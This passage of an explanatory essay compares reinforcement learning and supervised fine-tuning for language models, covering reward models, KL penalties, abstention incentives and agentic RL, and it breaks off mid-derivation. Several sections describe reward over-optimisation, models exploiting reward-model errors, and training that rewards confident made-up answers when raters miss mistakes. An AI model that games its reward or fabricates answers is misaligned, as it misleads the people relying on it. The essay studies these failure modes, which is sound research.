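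Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and developers often score only the final answer, which makes recovering from mistakes more valuable. A wrong step stays in the text, but a later line such as "that contradicts the first equation, so try again" can keep it from affecting the answer. A mistake that would have lost the whole reward then only adds some tokens, and the DAgger bound implies that practice on one's own mistakes is most useful when each mistake does so little harm.

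Published solutions probably contain few such lines, much as the expert's laps contained few near-falls, because people tend to publish the finished argument and leave out the false starts. Developers could write demonstrations of recovery, or have an expert correct the model's own attempts, as in DAgger. Long reasoning therefore strengthens the case for training on the model's own mistakes, with or without a reward.

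### Three arguments for scores

Other arguments for RL apply even to answers of a few words. *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) sets out several of them to explain why demonstrations may not be enough. Goldberg counts any method that uses an external scoring function as RL, so his arguments support scoring a model's own answers, and not PPO in particular.

One argument is that most questions have many good answers, but a demonstration contains only one. SFT pushes the model away from the others, even from phrasings it already produces easily (such as B in the three-answer example), whereas with scoring, any good answer can receive a high score.

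Goldberg found this intuitive but wrote that he was "still not convinced", since supervised learning works very well in practice. The three-answer example also gives reason for doubt. If half of the demonstrations show B and half show C, the loss is lowest when each has a probability of 0.5, so the problem is too few demonstrations, not the loss itself. Training on scores does not keep answers varied. B starts out three times as likely as C, and the expected policy gradient widens that ratio, so training ends with more than three quarters of the probability on B.

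Goldberg gives more weight to negative feedback. Demonstrations contain only right answers, so a learner that relies on them alone can settle on a rule that is too broad, and more demonstrations will not expose the error if the teacher leaves out the cases that matter. Suppose every demonstrated question rests on a true premise. A model could learn to accept the premise of any question, and further demonstrations of the same kind would fit that rule. If the model can try its rule on a question with a false premise, a bad score will show that the rule is wrong. Goldberg notes that when a learner can test its rule this way, even a teacher who deliberately withholds examples cannot mislead it, as long as the teacher's verdicts are truthful.

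In practice, negative feedback covers only mistakes that the model makes in training and raters notice. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT still sometimes failed to detect false premises after its RL stage. Negative feedback also does not require a policy gradient, since several later methods put rejected answers into a supervised loss.

Another argument is that judging is easier than writing. Someone who could not write a good sonnet may still be able to pick the better of two. A model trained on demonstrations is limited by how well the labellers write, whereas one trained on comparisons is limited by how well they judge and can therefore learn to write better than they do.

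This depends heavily on the task. Foster and colleagues justify imitation learning by claiming the reverse, that in many domains a task, such as grasping an object with a robot arm, is simple to demonstrate but hard to design a reward for. A specialist report can take as much expertise to check as to write. Swamy and colleagues develop the related idea that a network for judging answers may be easier to learn than one for writing them.

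### Teaching a model to make things up

Goldberg's central argument comes from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the developers of InstructGPT. Schulman presented it at the University of California, Berkeley, in an April 2023 talk, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Progress and Challenges*. As Goldberg spells it out, it concerns questions that a model has to answer from what it learned in training, such as "What are common causes of flu?" He leaves aside creative writing and tasks that supply their own source text, such as summarising. In this argument, a model "knows" an answer if its earlier training has given it a basis for producing that answer. The steps are:

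1. Developers want the model to answer when it knows the answer and to say so when it does not.
2. The people who write demonstrations cannot tell what the model knows.
3. Some demonstrations will therefore state facts that the model does not know.
4. Training on these examples raises the probability of answers for which the model has no basis. If it only memorises them, little harm follows. If it generalises, it learns to produce specific answers whether or not it knows them.
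5. When people score the model's own answers, made-up answers usually get low scores because they are usually wrong, and the model learns to rely on what it knows or to abstain.

Goldberg concludes that training for this kind of question must use RL. He thinks this argument is stronger than the others because it "provably holds".

To illustrate the fourth step, suppose a question asks for the birth year of a minor painter, and the model has no basis for choosing among 50 plausible years. A labeller looks up the answer and writes "1871". If labellers answer every such question, the model minimises its expected loss on new ones by giving each plausible year a probability of 2% and "I don't know" a probability of zero. It then gets 98% of its sampled answers wrong, even though its probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

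Goldberg discusses developers who train an open model to copy the answers of OpenAI's models. Because their knowledge differs, the open model learns to make up answers to questions that only OpenAI's models could answer. It may also learn the opposite error, abstaining on questions that it could have answered.

In the comments under Goldberg's post, one reader argued that fine-tuning the whole network could add the missing fact, just as pretraining does, so the model would be learning rather than guessing. A later reply was that a model that learns the populations of some countries during fine-tuning still doesn't know those of the rest. It may still have learned to answer such questions with a number.

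### When abstaining pays

The last step of Schulman's argument depends on how the scores treat errors. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and an error −c. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected reward for answering is p − c(1 − p). This is better than abstaining only if

p > c / (1 + c).

With a penalty of c = 1, answering is better than abstaining when confidence is above 50%. The threshold rises to 75% with c = 3 and 90% with c = 9. For the painter's birth year, p is 0.02, so abstaining is better even with a penalty of 0.1.

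With c = 0, however, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. RL that rewards correct answers but treats errors the same as abstentions therefore encourages guessing, just as SFT on unknown facts does. RL protects against made-up answers only when it penalizes errors more than abstentions. Goldberg suggests high scores for correct answers, medium-low scores for abstaining and strongly negative scores for errors, but warns that this is not easy to get right.

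The learner must also sometimes abstain during training, or there will be no abstentions to reward, so Goldberg proposes starting with supervised examples of "I don't know". The network must also contain a signal that separates questions it can answer from those it cannot. Without one, training can only find a single policy for all questions. If the model is right 60% of the time overall, that policy is to always answer when c = 1 and never answer when c = 3.

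Raters are a further difficulty, because they do not catch every error. Suppose they notice a fraction q of the errors and score the rest as correct. The average reward for an error is then (1 − q) − qc, and answering pays if

p > 1 − 1 / [q(1 + c)].

With c = 3, the confidence threshold for answering is 75% if raters catch every error and 50% if they catch half. If they catch a quarter or fewer, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining, however low the model's confidence is. RL then favours making up a plausible answer over admitting ignorance, and the problem is worse if raters also prefer answers that agree with them.

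InstructGPT's labellers ranked answers, so nobody set a value for c directly. When the criteria conflicted, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first during training and asked labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. Labellers who rank for helpfulness may well place a plausible guess above "I don't know".

### Tests of the argument

A reader commenting on Goldberg's post pointed to an apparent counterexample, a chart in the InstructGPT paper in which the SFT models made up facts less often than the RL models. Another replied that the chart pools three model sizes, and that SFT did better only at the largest size, by a modest margin. The result does count against a general claim that RLHF makes models make up fewer facts, but it does not test Schulman's argument. The chart covers tasks such as summarising, in which the answer should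 contain only information from the supplied text, and Goldberg had restricted the argument to questions without such a text.

Two years later, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They studied fine-tuning examples that introduce concepts beyond the base model's knowledge, and found that when a fine-tuned model makes something up, its answer tends to mirror the responses attached to those examples. Changing those responses, for instance to "I don't know", can therefore change how the model responds to other unfamiliar questions. They checked this in controlled experiments with both SFT and RL.

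These findings support the fourth step of the argument, that demonstrations of unknown facts affect how a model answers other questions it cannot answer. They also weaken the conclusion that only RL can solve the problem. A developer could ask the base model each question several times, keep the demonstration if the model is usually right, and otherwise replace it with "I don't know". SFT on the filtered data would no longer teach the model to answer every question, even those it cannot answer correctly.

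To filter the data, though, the developer has to sample the model's answers and check them against a key, which is much of what Goldberg wanted from RL. The argument shows that training needs information about what the model knows, and that demonstrators cannot supply this without testing the model. Either a supervised loss or a policy gradient can then use the test results. RL has the practical advantage of continuing to test the model as it changes, while a filter built on the base model gradually goes out of date.

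### Early evidence, 2020 to 2023

The early experiments compared whole training pipelines, so they cannot test any one of these arguments separately. In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes the same sequence of stages that InstructGPT later used. The dataset contained more than 64,000 comparisons. According to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022), human judges preferred the models' summaries to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time.

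A perfect imitator of the reference summaries would have scored 50%, so the result fits the claim that human judgement can take a model beyond its demonstrations. But the references were a modest standard. According to a forum summary of the project, also titled *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, their quality varied, and beating them does not make the model superhuman. The models also did well on news articles without training on news summaries. After controlling for length, OpenAI found that judges rated its 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries above the human-written references there too.

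Ouyang and colleagues later compared RL with SFT on a much wider range of tasks. On prompts from customers whose data was not used in training, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73% of the time. Much of the improvement over GPT-3 had already come from SFT, since labellers also preferred the SFT model to GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to the prompted version 71% of the time. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Labellers who had produced none of the training data gave similar rankings.

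The 73% figure is the most relevant, but the RL model had received more human feedback than the other model, because it was trained on the labellers' rankings as well as the demonstrations. The team did not test whether using the same labelling effort to collect more demonstrations instead of rankings would have closed the gap.

The paper's main truthfulness figures compare InstructGPT with GPT-3, so they cannot separate the effect of RL from that of SFT. In tasks that supplied a source text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. When instructed to reply "I have no comment" if uncertain, the RL models tended to give true but uninformative answers instead of confident falsehoods, and did so more reliably than GPT-3.

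*LIMA* (2023) reported a result that favoured demonstrations. It fine-tuned a pretrained model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without RL, and compared one answer from this model with one from each of five others on 300 test prompts. In human ratings, the fine-tuned model outperformed DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and a 65-billion-parameter version of Alpaca, an instruction-following model trained on 52,000 examples. Judges often rated its answers as at least equal to GPT-4's. *LIMA* presented these results as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it a style of answering.

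The comparison with Alpaca is good evidence that a few well-chosen demonstrations can improve a model more than many ordinary ones. The comparison with DaVinci003 is weaker evidence about RL because the two models started from different pretrained networks. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such studies show only that superficial methods can align a model to some degree, and do not establish how much of alignment is superficial.

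*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tests the hypothesis directly by comparing a model fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 general examples with models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of a specific task, either school mathematics or multi-step reasoning questions. The task-specific models were far more accurate on their own tasks. A gain that large is hard to explain if fine-tuning changes only the style of the answers.

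## The language model as an agent

A language model that learns from scores on its own answers is an RL system in the ordinary sense, but that does not show what its environment is or how many decisions it makes. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT's environment as one that presents a random customer prompt, receives a response, returns a reward determined by the reward model, and ends the episode. The next prompt does not depend on the last response, and no customer reads the answer.

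### One action or several hundred

The language model is the policy and the prompt is the initial state. Researchers describe the rest of the loop in two ways, depending on what they count as an action.

| Part of the loop | Whole answer as one action | Each token as an action |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt | The prompt and all tokens so far |
| Action | A complete answer | The next token |
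| Transition | None, since the episode ends | Append the token to the text |
| Reward | One score, minus a KL penalty | A KL penalty at every token, plus the score at the last one |
| Length of an episode | One step | One step per token |

The one-action version is a contextual bandit, a bandit problem in which the player sees some information (the context) before choosing a lever. The prompt is the context, and each possible answer is a lever. The token version is the Markov decision process for text from the comparison with behaviour cloning. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) applies it to RLHF.

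Leaving aside the KL penalty, the basic policy gradient is the same whether each token is an action or the whole response is one action. If the only reward comes at the end, every token has the same return, so the token terms add up to R(y) × ∇ ln π(y | x), which is the update for the whole response as a single action.

The updates differ only if an algorithm gives tokens in the same answer different amounts of credit. Such an algorithm needs a value function V(s), the expected reward from state s onwards. A token's advantage is the change in value when the model adds it. Suppose the answers in the three-answer example are two tokens long, and A and B start with the same token while C starts with another. The expected reward is 0.4 before the first token. It falls to 0.33 if the model adds the shared token, because A is twice as likely as B, and rises to 1 if the model adds C's first token.

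If the model samples B, the one-action method gives both tokens B's full advantage of +0.6. The token-level method gives the first token −0.07, because that token usually leads to the bad answer, and the second +0.67. These sum to +0.6, and over many samples both methods produce the same average update. The token-level method's updates are less noisy if the values are right.

In practice a second network has to estimate the values, and its errors affect the updates. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) tested whether these estimates help. PPO's λ setting controls how much it relies on them instead of the actual reward. Across four settings from 0 to 1, the more PPO relied on the estimates, the lower the reward it achieved.

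They also compared training methods on Reddit summaries and on a dialogue dataset from the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 judged how often each model's output beat a reference answer from the dataset.

| Method | Action | Summaries, Pythia model | Dialogue, Pythia model | Dialogue, Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with a baseline | Whole answer | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Policy gradient with a value network | Token | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
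| PPO | Token | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| RLOO, four samples per prompt | Whole answer | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each answer's reward with the average for the other answers to the same prompt. Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that modelling partial answers is unnecessary in RLHF. The closest test of that claim is the comparison between the top two rows, which differ by only 0.3 to 3 percentage points, so treating tokens as separate actions seems to do little good or harm. PPO's 32% is harder to interpret because its dialogue answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 47 for REINFORCE, and GPT-4 is known to favour longer answers when judging.

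Discounting does not arise in the one-action version, but it would distort training in the token version. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 would be worth 0.83 at the end of a 20-token answer and 0.14 at the end of a 200-token answer, so the model would learn to write short answers regardless of quality. Lambert notes that RLHF implementations usually set γ to 1, which makes every token count as part of the same action.

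### A reward learned from comparisons

In chess, the rules determine who has won. In RLHF, the score comes from a network that developers trained by supervised learning on people's choices. The training assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Every answer y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and the probability that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ is

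P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores predict an even split. A difference of 1 predicts that labellers will prefer the higher-scoring answer 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 73% of the time, a difference of 2 predicts 88%, and a difference of 3 predicts 95%.

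If a labeller preferred the answer y_w to the answer y_l, the loss is

−ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

The reward model's loss is the cross-entropy loss again, with two possible outcomes instead of a whole vocabulary. If the model scores one answer 1 point above another, its loss is 0.31 when the labeller agreed and 1.31 when the labeller disagreed. If labellers prefer the first answer 73% of the time, a difference of 1 point gives the lowest average loss. Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data when they shuffled all the pairs together, because pairs from the same ranking share answers, so they processed all the pairs from each ranking together.

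The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change it. Before starting RL, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. Labellers compare only answers to the same prompt, so their comparisons do not determine whether a score of 3 on one prompt is better than a score of 2 on another. This is a further reason to compare each answer with others to the same prompt.

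The difference between two answers' scores reflects how consistently people prefer one answer, not how much the choice matters. If 95% of labellers prefer an answer without a typo to the same answer with one, the reward model should learn a difference of 2.9. If only 60% prefer an answer with a safe drug dose to one with a dangerous dose, because the error is hard to notice, the difference is 0.4. In an RL stage that maximises this score, fixing the typo therefore raises the score about seven times as much as fixing the dose.

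The comparisons also don't determine how credit should be divided among the tokens of an answer. Rafailov and colleagues write a token-level version of the Bradley–Terry model in which an answer's score is the sum of its tokens' rewards. Many different sets of token rewards add up to the same score. They also point out a mismatch in standard RLHF, where the reward model treats an answer as a single action but PPO optimises it token by token.

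Comparisons of whole answers can teach a model something about individual tokens. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on such comparisons using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the position from entry level to management. When they compared the trained model's probability for each token with the reference model's, both errors stood out, while the other tokens' values stayed much the same. They inspected a handful of examples by eye and call for larger studies.

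### The KL-penalised objective

The RL stage does not maximise the reward model's score alone. It maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

over prompts x from the dataset and answers y sampled from the current model π. The first term is the reward model's score. The ratio in the second shows how much more likely the answer is under the current model than under the reference model π_ref, usually the SFT model. Averaged over the current model's answers, the logarithm of this ratio is KL(π‖π_ref). The coefficient β sets the price of moving away from the reference model, and Ahmadian and colleagues used 0.03 for summaries and 0.1 for dialogue. (The pretraining text in InstructGPT's RL stage enters as one more term, with its own coefficient.)

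The three-answer example shows the effect of the penalty when the reference model has the starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and β is 0.1. A model that always gives C has an average reward of 1 and a KL divergence of ln 10, about 2.30, so the objective is 0.77. Always giving B raises the objective to 0.88, and giving B three quarters of the time and C one quarter, which keeps their original ratio, raises it to 0.91. All three policies have the same average reward, so only the penalty favours keeping both good answers. The best policy under this objective has an exact formula, which reweights the reference model's probabilities according to the reward.

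An ordinary RL reward comes from the environment and depends on what the agent did and what happened next. The KL penalty instead depends on how probable the action was under two models. A chess program with a similar penalty, and a reference model trained on human games, would lose points for moves that people rarely play, even if those moves won the game.

Developers accept this tradeoff because they do not fully trust the reward model and want to keep what pretraining provided. According to Ahmadian and colleagues, models trained without the penalty become less coherent. Lambert describes much RLHF research as deciding how to use a "KL budget", the distance that training can move the model from its starting point.

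### Why the agent has to be pretrained

Standard RL experiments usually start with a network whose parameters are random. A language model that started this way could not learn from rewards. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, different strings of 20 tokens. Even if 10⁶⁰ of them were acceptable answers to a prompt, a random policy would produce one about once in 10³⁴ attempts. Every other attempt would get a low score, and the scores would give almost no indication of which attempts were closer to an acceptable answer.

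Pretraining and SFT remove most of this difficulty. Ahmadian and colleagues found that, after the first token of an answer, a fine-tuned Llama model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gave about 60% of the probability to the most likely next token and more than 90% to the top 16. If the top token had a probability of 0.6 at each of 20 steps, the most likely string would appear about once in 27,000 samples, and most of the remaining probability would go to other readable text.

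They use this concentration to explain why simple policy gradients work for RLHF, although earlier researchers, who started from random or weak models, had found them too noisy for language. PPO limits the size of its updates to guard against instability, but in their own RLHF runs this limit applied less than 5% of the time on average, and removing it made no meaningful difference.

Learning from reward therefore makes only a small adjustment to a policy that can already write, and much of the debate about RLHF is over whether such a small adjustment should be called RL.

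### "Just barely RL"

Karpathy argued in a 2024 post, *RLHF is just barely RL*, that RLHF hardly counts as reinforcement learning. He compared it with the training of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which played games, received a reward for winning, and eventually beat the best human players. To train AlphaGo by RLHF, developers would show people pairs of board positions and ask which they preferred. After perhaps 100,000 comparisons, they would train a reward model on the answers and teach the program to reach positions that scored well.

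Karpathy gives two reasons why this would fail. People's impressions of a position can be wrong, so the program would be trained for something other than winning. Worse, the reward model is a large network that learned from a limited set of positions, and optimisation would find strange positions that the network rates highly by accident. Willison (2024) quotes him calling the reward model for chatbots "just a vibe check". Karpathy also says that a chatbot optimised against it for too long may start answering prompts with "The the the the the the". Developers therefore stop after a few hundred or a few thousand steps, whereas AlphaGo could keep improving.

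He still considered RLHF useful, mainly because people can judge a poem more easily than write one. The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's secret ingredient may be holding back LLM capabilities* reports that he saw it as a stopgap while conventional RL was not yet feasible for language models. The difficulty was finding a reward for open-ended work, since nobody has a measure of a good joke or a good summary that is as objective as winning a game.

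*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) is by David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, who wrote the standard RL textbook with Barto. They argue more generally that training on human text and human ratings has produced systems with very broad abilities but no way to find out for themselves what works. They object to ratings mainly because these are "human prejudgement", meaning that an expert decides whether a recipe, a training plan or an experiment is good before anyone has tried it.

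Silver and Sutton want grounded rewards, which measure what happens after the agent acts. A health assistant's reward might be based on the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's on exam results. They also want agents to keep acting and learning for months or years, whereas current systems answer a question and start again. They say RLHF bypassed much of what RL researchers had developed for such settings, because human experts stand in for learned value functions and human data reduces the need to explore.

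Some of this criticism concerns the purpose of AI research. Giving a system what people already know does not answer "how it can learn for itself to solve problems", as Silver put it in a talk reported by Physics World. Someone can share his interest in that question and still think RLHF is RL. The technical criticisms are that RLHF's reward is a proxy, that nothing in its environment responds to the model, and that its episodes are too short. A training method can have any one of these faults without the others.

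### How bad is the proxy?

The reward model's score is a proxy, but so is a reward for capturing pieces in chess, and a program trained on that reward would still learn by RL. Karpathy's point is better understood as a limit on how much RL can achieve before the score stops tracking quality, a problem known as reward over-optimisation. The limit is real and is the best justification for the word "barely".

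How far ratings are from the goal also varies by task. Silver and Sutton count a user's report that a cake was tasty as a grounded reward, because the user has eaten the cake. By the same standard, a labeller who laughs at a joke is reporting a consequence of the answer, while one who rates advice about back pain has only read it. RLHF's data therefore contains both prejudgement and experience, and the objection is strongest for answers whose value depends on what happens after someone reads them.

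Silver and Sutton say that relying on prejudgement usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because an agent cannot discover a strategy that raters fail to appreciate. OpenAI's summarisation models showed that this ceiling is set by what people can recognise as good rather than by what they can write themselves. A preference-based reward gives an agent no reason to propose a research plan that would work but looks wrong to every expert.

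A reward based on measurements instead of ratings is still a proxy. For example, a tutor rewarded for exam results may teach exam technique. Silver and Sutton suggest a reward function that combines several measurements and changes in response to the user's satisfaction, so that people can correct mistakes as they appear, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee alignment. *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to their essay, stresses that the discussion concerns future systems in which RL is much more central than in reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3.

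### An environment that does not respond

The criticism that RLHF lacks a real environment is accurate for training on single answers, because the model generates every token in its context after the prompt. A simulation with fixed rules can still be a real environment, as it was for AlphaGo, because the program does not choose its opponent's replies.

If nothing new arrives while the model writes, researchers can treat a whole answer as one action, because choosing tokens one at a time gives the model no information it lacked at the start. A Go player, by contrast, cannot choose 100 moves in advance, because the right next move depends on the opponent's last one.

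Silver and Sutton's remark about value functions needs a qualification, because InstructGPT's PPO does train a value function, which Ouyang and colleagues initialised from the reward model. But this function predicts the reward model's score rather than whether the answer will help the person who asked.

Because the environment is this simple, developers can sample as many answers as they like to the same prompt and compare them, which RLOO and GRPO depend on. This isn't possible in a setting like medicine, where a doctor cannot treat the same patient repeatedly from the same starting point.

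### Where the episode ends

Counting tokens as actions turns a one-step problem into one with several hundred steps, but the episode still ends with the answer, before any later consequences of it. The value of a clarifying question such as "Which version of the program are you using?" depends on the user's reply and how much it improves the next answer. Single-answer training stops before the reply, so the question's reward is only a reward model's prediction of how labellers would judge it. Rafailov and colleagues mention this single-turn setup as one reason why teaching models to hold good conversations has been difficult.

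Developers choose where an episode ends, so a short horizon is a feature of particular training runs and not of language models themselves. Short episodes take little compute, and the final score depends on only one answer, but they limit the kinds of behaviour that training can reward. Silver and Sutton accept that agents pursuing goals over long periods give people fewer opportunities to intervene and therefore require a high level of trust.

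### Tools and real transitions

Karpathy wrote in 2024 that nobody had convincingly shown production-grade "actual RL" on a language model in an open domain. In his review of 2025, which Willison (2025) quotes, he wrote that RL with verifiable rewards had become a major new stage of training that year. He was referring to training on mathematics and programming puzzles.

Verifiable rewards weaken the objection that the reward is only a proxy, since the score no longer depends on a learned model of what people like. But they do not by themselves supply an environment. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning about a maths problem and then gives an answer for checking receives no outside input between the problem and the score, so the task is still a contextual bandit problem, though a harder one.

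Tools change this. *SENTINEL* (2026) defines agentic RL as training in which a language model takes actions such as tool calls, observes the feedback from an executable environment, and receives rewards for the task or for steps along the way. *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, documents a setup of this kind with three sorts of task:

- In software engineering tasks, the model works inside a container, an isolated copy of a computer system that holds a code repository. It reads logs, runs tests, edits files and submits a patch that should fix a reported problem.
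- In tool-use tasks, the model calls functions in more than 150 simulated domains over several turns with a user. The reward depends on whether it brings the simulated system into the correct state, and the developers randomise the names of tools and parameters so that the model cannot rely on memorised ones.
- In search tasks, the model issues queries, reads what comes back, and answers after one or more rounds.

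In the software tasks, the model might run the tests and see one fail with an error message about a date in the wrong format. The container returns this message, and the model may have had no way to predict it. The environment's factors in the formula for a trajectory's probability are no longer all equal to 1. The text now alternates between tokens the model chose and tokens the container returned, and the policy gradient applies only to the model's tokens.

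The text so far is also no longer the full state. Whether the model's patch works can depend on a file it has not opened, so reading that file is valuable in a way that no action in single-answer RLHF is. The model has to act to find out what to do next, like the person walking around to find phone reception.

Tool use undermines the argument for treating everything the model writes as one action. Ahmadian and colleagues based that argument partly on transitions being deterministic and adding nothing, and their experiments used single answers of at most a few hundred tokens. When a model uses tools, two runs that start with the same command can diverge because a server times out in one of them. REINFORCE still works in principle, but a single final score must now account for dozens of commands and their results.

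Developers report the difficulties that RL researchers would expect. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model, lists sparse rewards, unstable feedback from the environment and coarse credit assignment. It also lists a problem specific to language models, which is overfitting to the harness (the software that presents tools to the model and carries out its commands). The developers varied the harness during training to keep the model from depending on one format. *ToolVerse* (2026) addresses credit assignment by estimating the advantage separately for each turn. A turn is everything the model writes before the environment responds, and it is a natural unit of action here, larger than a token and smaller than the whole attempt.

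The objection about the environment is therefore much weaker for these tasks. The simulated domains are artificial, but so was AlphaGo's board. The objection about horizons is somewhat weaker, since early commands affect later ones, but the tasks still end after a limited number of steps. Keye-VL's training system can pause a long attempt and resume it later, which saves computation but doesn't give the model the continuous stream of experience that Silver and Sutton describe.

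Passing tests is still a proxy for doing the task well. It is a more objective standard than pleasing a labeller, but tests cover only the faults that someone thought to check. Much of what people ask an assistant to do, such as explaining a diagnosis or commenting on a short story, cannot be checked by running the answer.

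## When reinforcement learning and supervised learning coincide

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is equivalent to a policy gradient method that gives every answer a reward of 1 and uses a demonstrator's samples instead of the model's own. The RL stage of RLHF also overlaps with supervised learning, because there is an exact formula for the policy that maximises its objective, and developers can train a model towards that policy with an ordinary classification loss. Each of these results rests on assumptions, and the two kinds of learning produce different models when those assumptions fail.

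### Keeping the good answers

In rejection sampling, developers sample answers from the model, discard the bad ones and fine-tune on the rest. The fine-tuning is plain SFT, but the filter amounts to a reward of 0 or 1. In a policy gradient with that reward, a discarded answer contributes 0 × ∇ ln π(y | x) and a kept answer contributes 1 × ∇ ln π(y | x). If the filter keeps a fraction p of the samples, then

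average of R(y) ∇ ln π(y | x) over all samples = p × average of ∇ ln π(y | x) over the kept samples.

The left side is the REINFORCE update, and the right side is p times the SFT update on the filtered data. In the three-answer example, the filter keeps 40% of the samples, of which three quarters are B and one quarter are C. The SFT gradient on these samples is their answer frequencies minus the model's probabilities: (0, 0.75, 0.25) − (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) = (−0.6, +0.45, +0.15). Multiplying by p = 0.4 gives (−0.24, +0.18, +0.06), which is the expected policy gradient.

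The factor p affects how much training each prompt receives. Suppose the model passes 90% of the time on an easy prompt and 1% of the time on a hard one. A developer who keeps every correct answer has 90 times as many examples for the easy prompt, which matches the weighting in REINFORCE. Keeping one correct answer per prompt gives both prompts the same weight.

The equality holds only while the samples come from the current model. Developers who use rejection sampling usually collect a large batch and train on it for many steps. A model trained until it fits the batch ends at (0, 0.75, 0.25). REINFORCE draws new samples after every update, and the share of B in those samples keeps growing.

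Failed answers also affect training differently once the samples are old. With samples from the current model, subtracting a baseline lets failures push probabilities down, but the baseline only reduces noise in the gradient estimate. On a fixed batch, a negative weight on a bad answer can lower its log-probability without limit, so the objective has no maximum and training can wreck the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes removing the failures as a simple way to avoid this. However, a model trained only on positive examples stays closer to the source of its data, so it makes less progress before it needs new samples. According to *Agent Q* (2024), sample-and-filter methods tend to do worse than standard RL at generating text, particularly on reasoning.

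### A lower bound on expected reward

Fitting a policy to its own better actions is an old idea in robotics. In 2007, Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal published a method called reward-weighted regression. The robot tries some actions, a regression fits the next policy to those actions with each weighted by its reward, and the process repeats. The rewards cannot be negative because they serve as weights.

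One exact round multiplies each action's probability by its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose C's reward is 0.5, while B's is still 1 and A's is 0. The ratio of B to C goes from 3:1 to 6:1 after one round and 96:1 after five. Repeated rounds therefore shift the distribution from the mixture of better actions that one round gives toward the single best action.

*Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) applies this reasoning to language models in three steps. Let μ(y) be the probability that the source of the data (a person or another model) produces the answer y.

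1. Write the model's expected reward as an average over the source's answers: J = Σ μ(y) × [π(y) / μ(y)] × R(y).
2. For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + ln u, with equality only at u = 1. Applying this to the ratio π(y) / μ(y) gives J ≥ Σ μ(y) R(y) [1 + ln π(y) − ln μ(y)].
3. The terms without π do not change during training, so J ≥ Σ μ(y) R(y) ln π(y) + a constant.

If R is 1 for answers that pass a filter and 0 for the rest, the remaining sum is the average log-probability of the kept answers, multiplied by the fraction kept. Lowering the SFT loss on filtered data therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward.

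The derivation assumes that no reward is negative, since a negative reward would reverse the inequality. Qin and Springenberg also assume that the model gives probability only to answers the source could have produced. The bound applies to the reward the filter defines, so if curators keep answers that merely look correct, SFT raises a lower bound on how often the model's answers look correct.

The bound can also be loose. If the three-answer model generates its own training data, the bound equals the expected reward of 0.4 before training. After the model has fitted the filtered answers, its expected reward is 1, but the bound is only 0.4 × (1 + ln 2.5), about 0.77. A model that always gives B also has an expected reward of 1, but its bound is minus infinity because it gives zero probability to C, which is in the filtered data. SFT on filtered data therefore favours giving some probability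 to every answer that passed the filter, while expected reward is the same whether the model gives both B and C or only B.

Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by giving more weight to answers that are more probable under a recent copy of the model than under the source. They limit these weights so that a few answers don't dominate. In their experiments, this importance-weighted SFT outperformed ordinary SFT on the same data and reached 66.7% on the 2024 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition.

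### The reward inside SFT

The comparison can also run in the other direction, by asking which reward would make a policy gradient on the model's own samples equal to SFT. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, derive it for a dataset with one reference answer y* per prompt. The SFT update is ∇ ln π(y* | x). Multiplying and dividing by the model's probabilities turns this into an average over its own answers:

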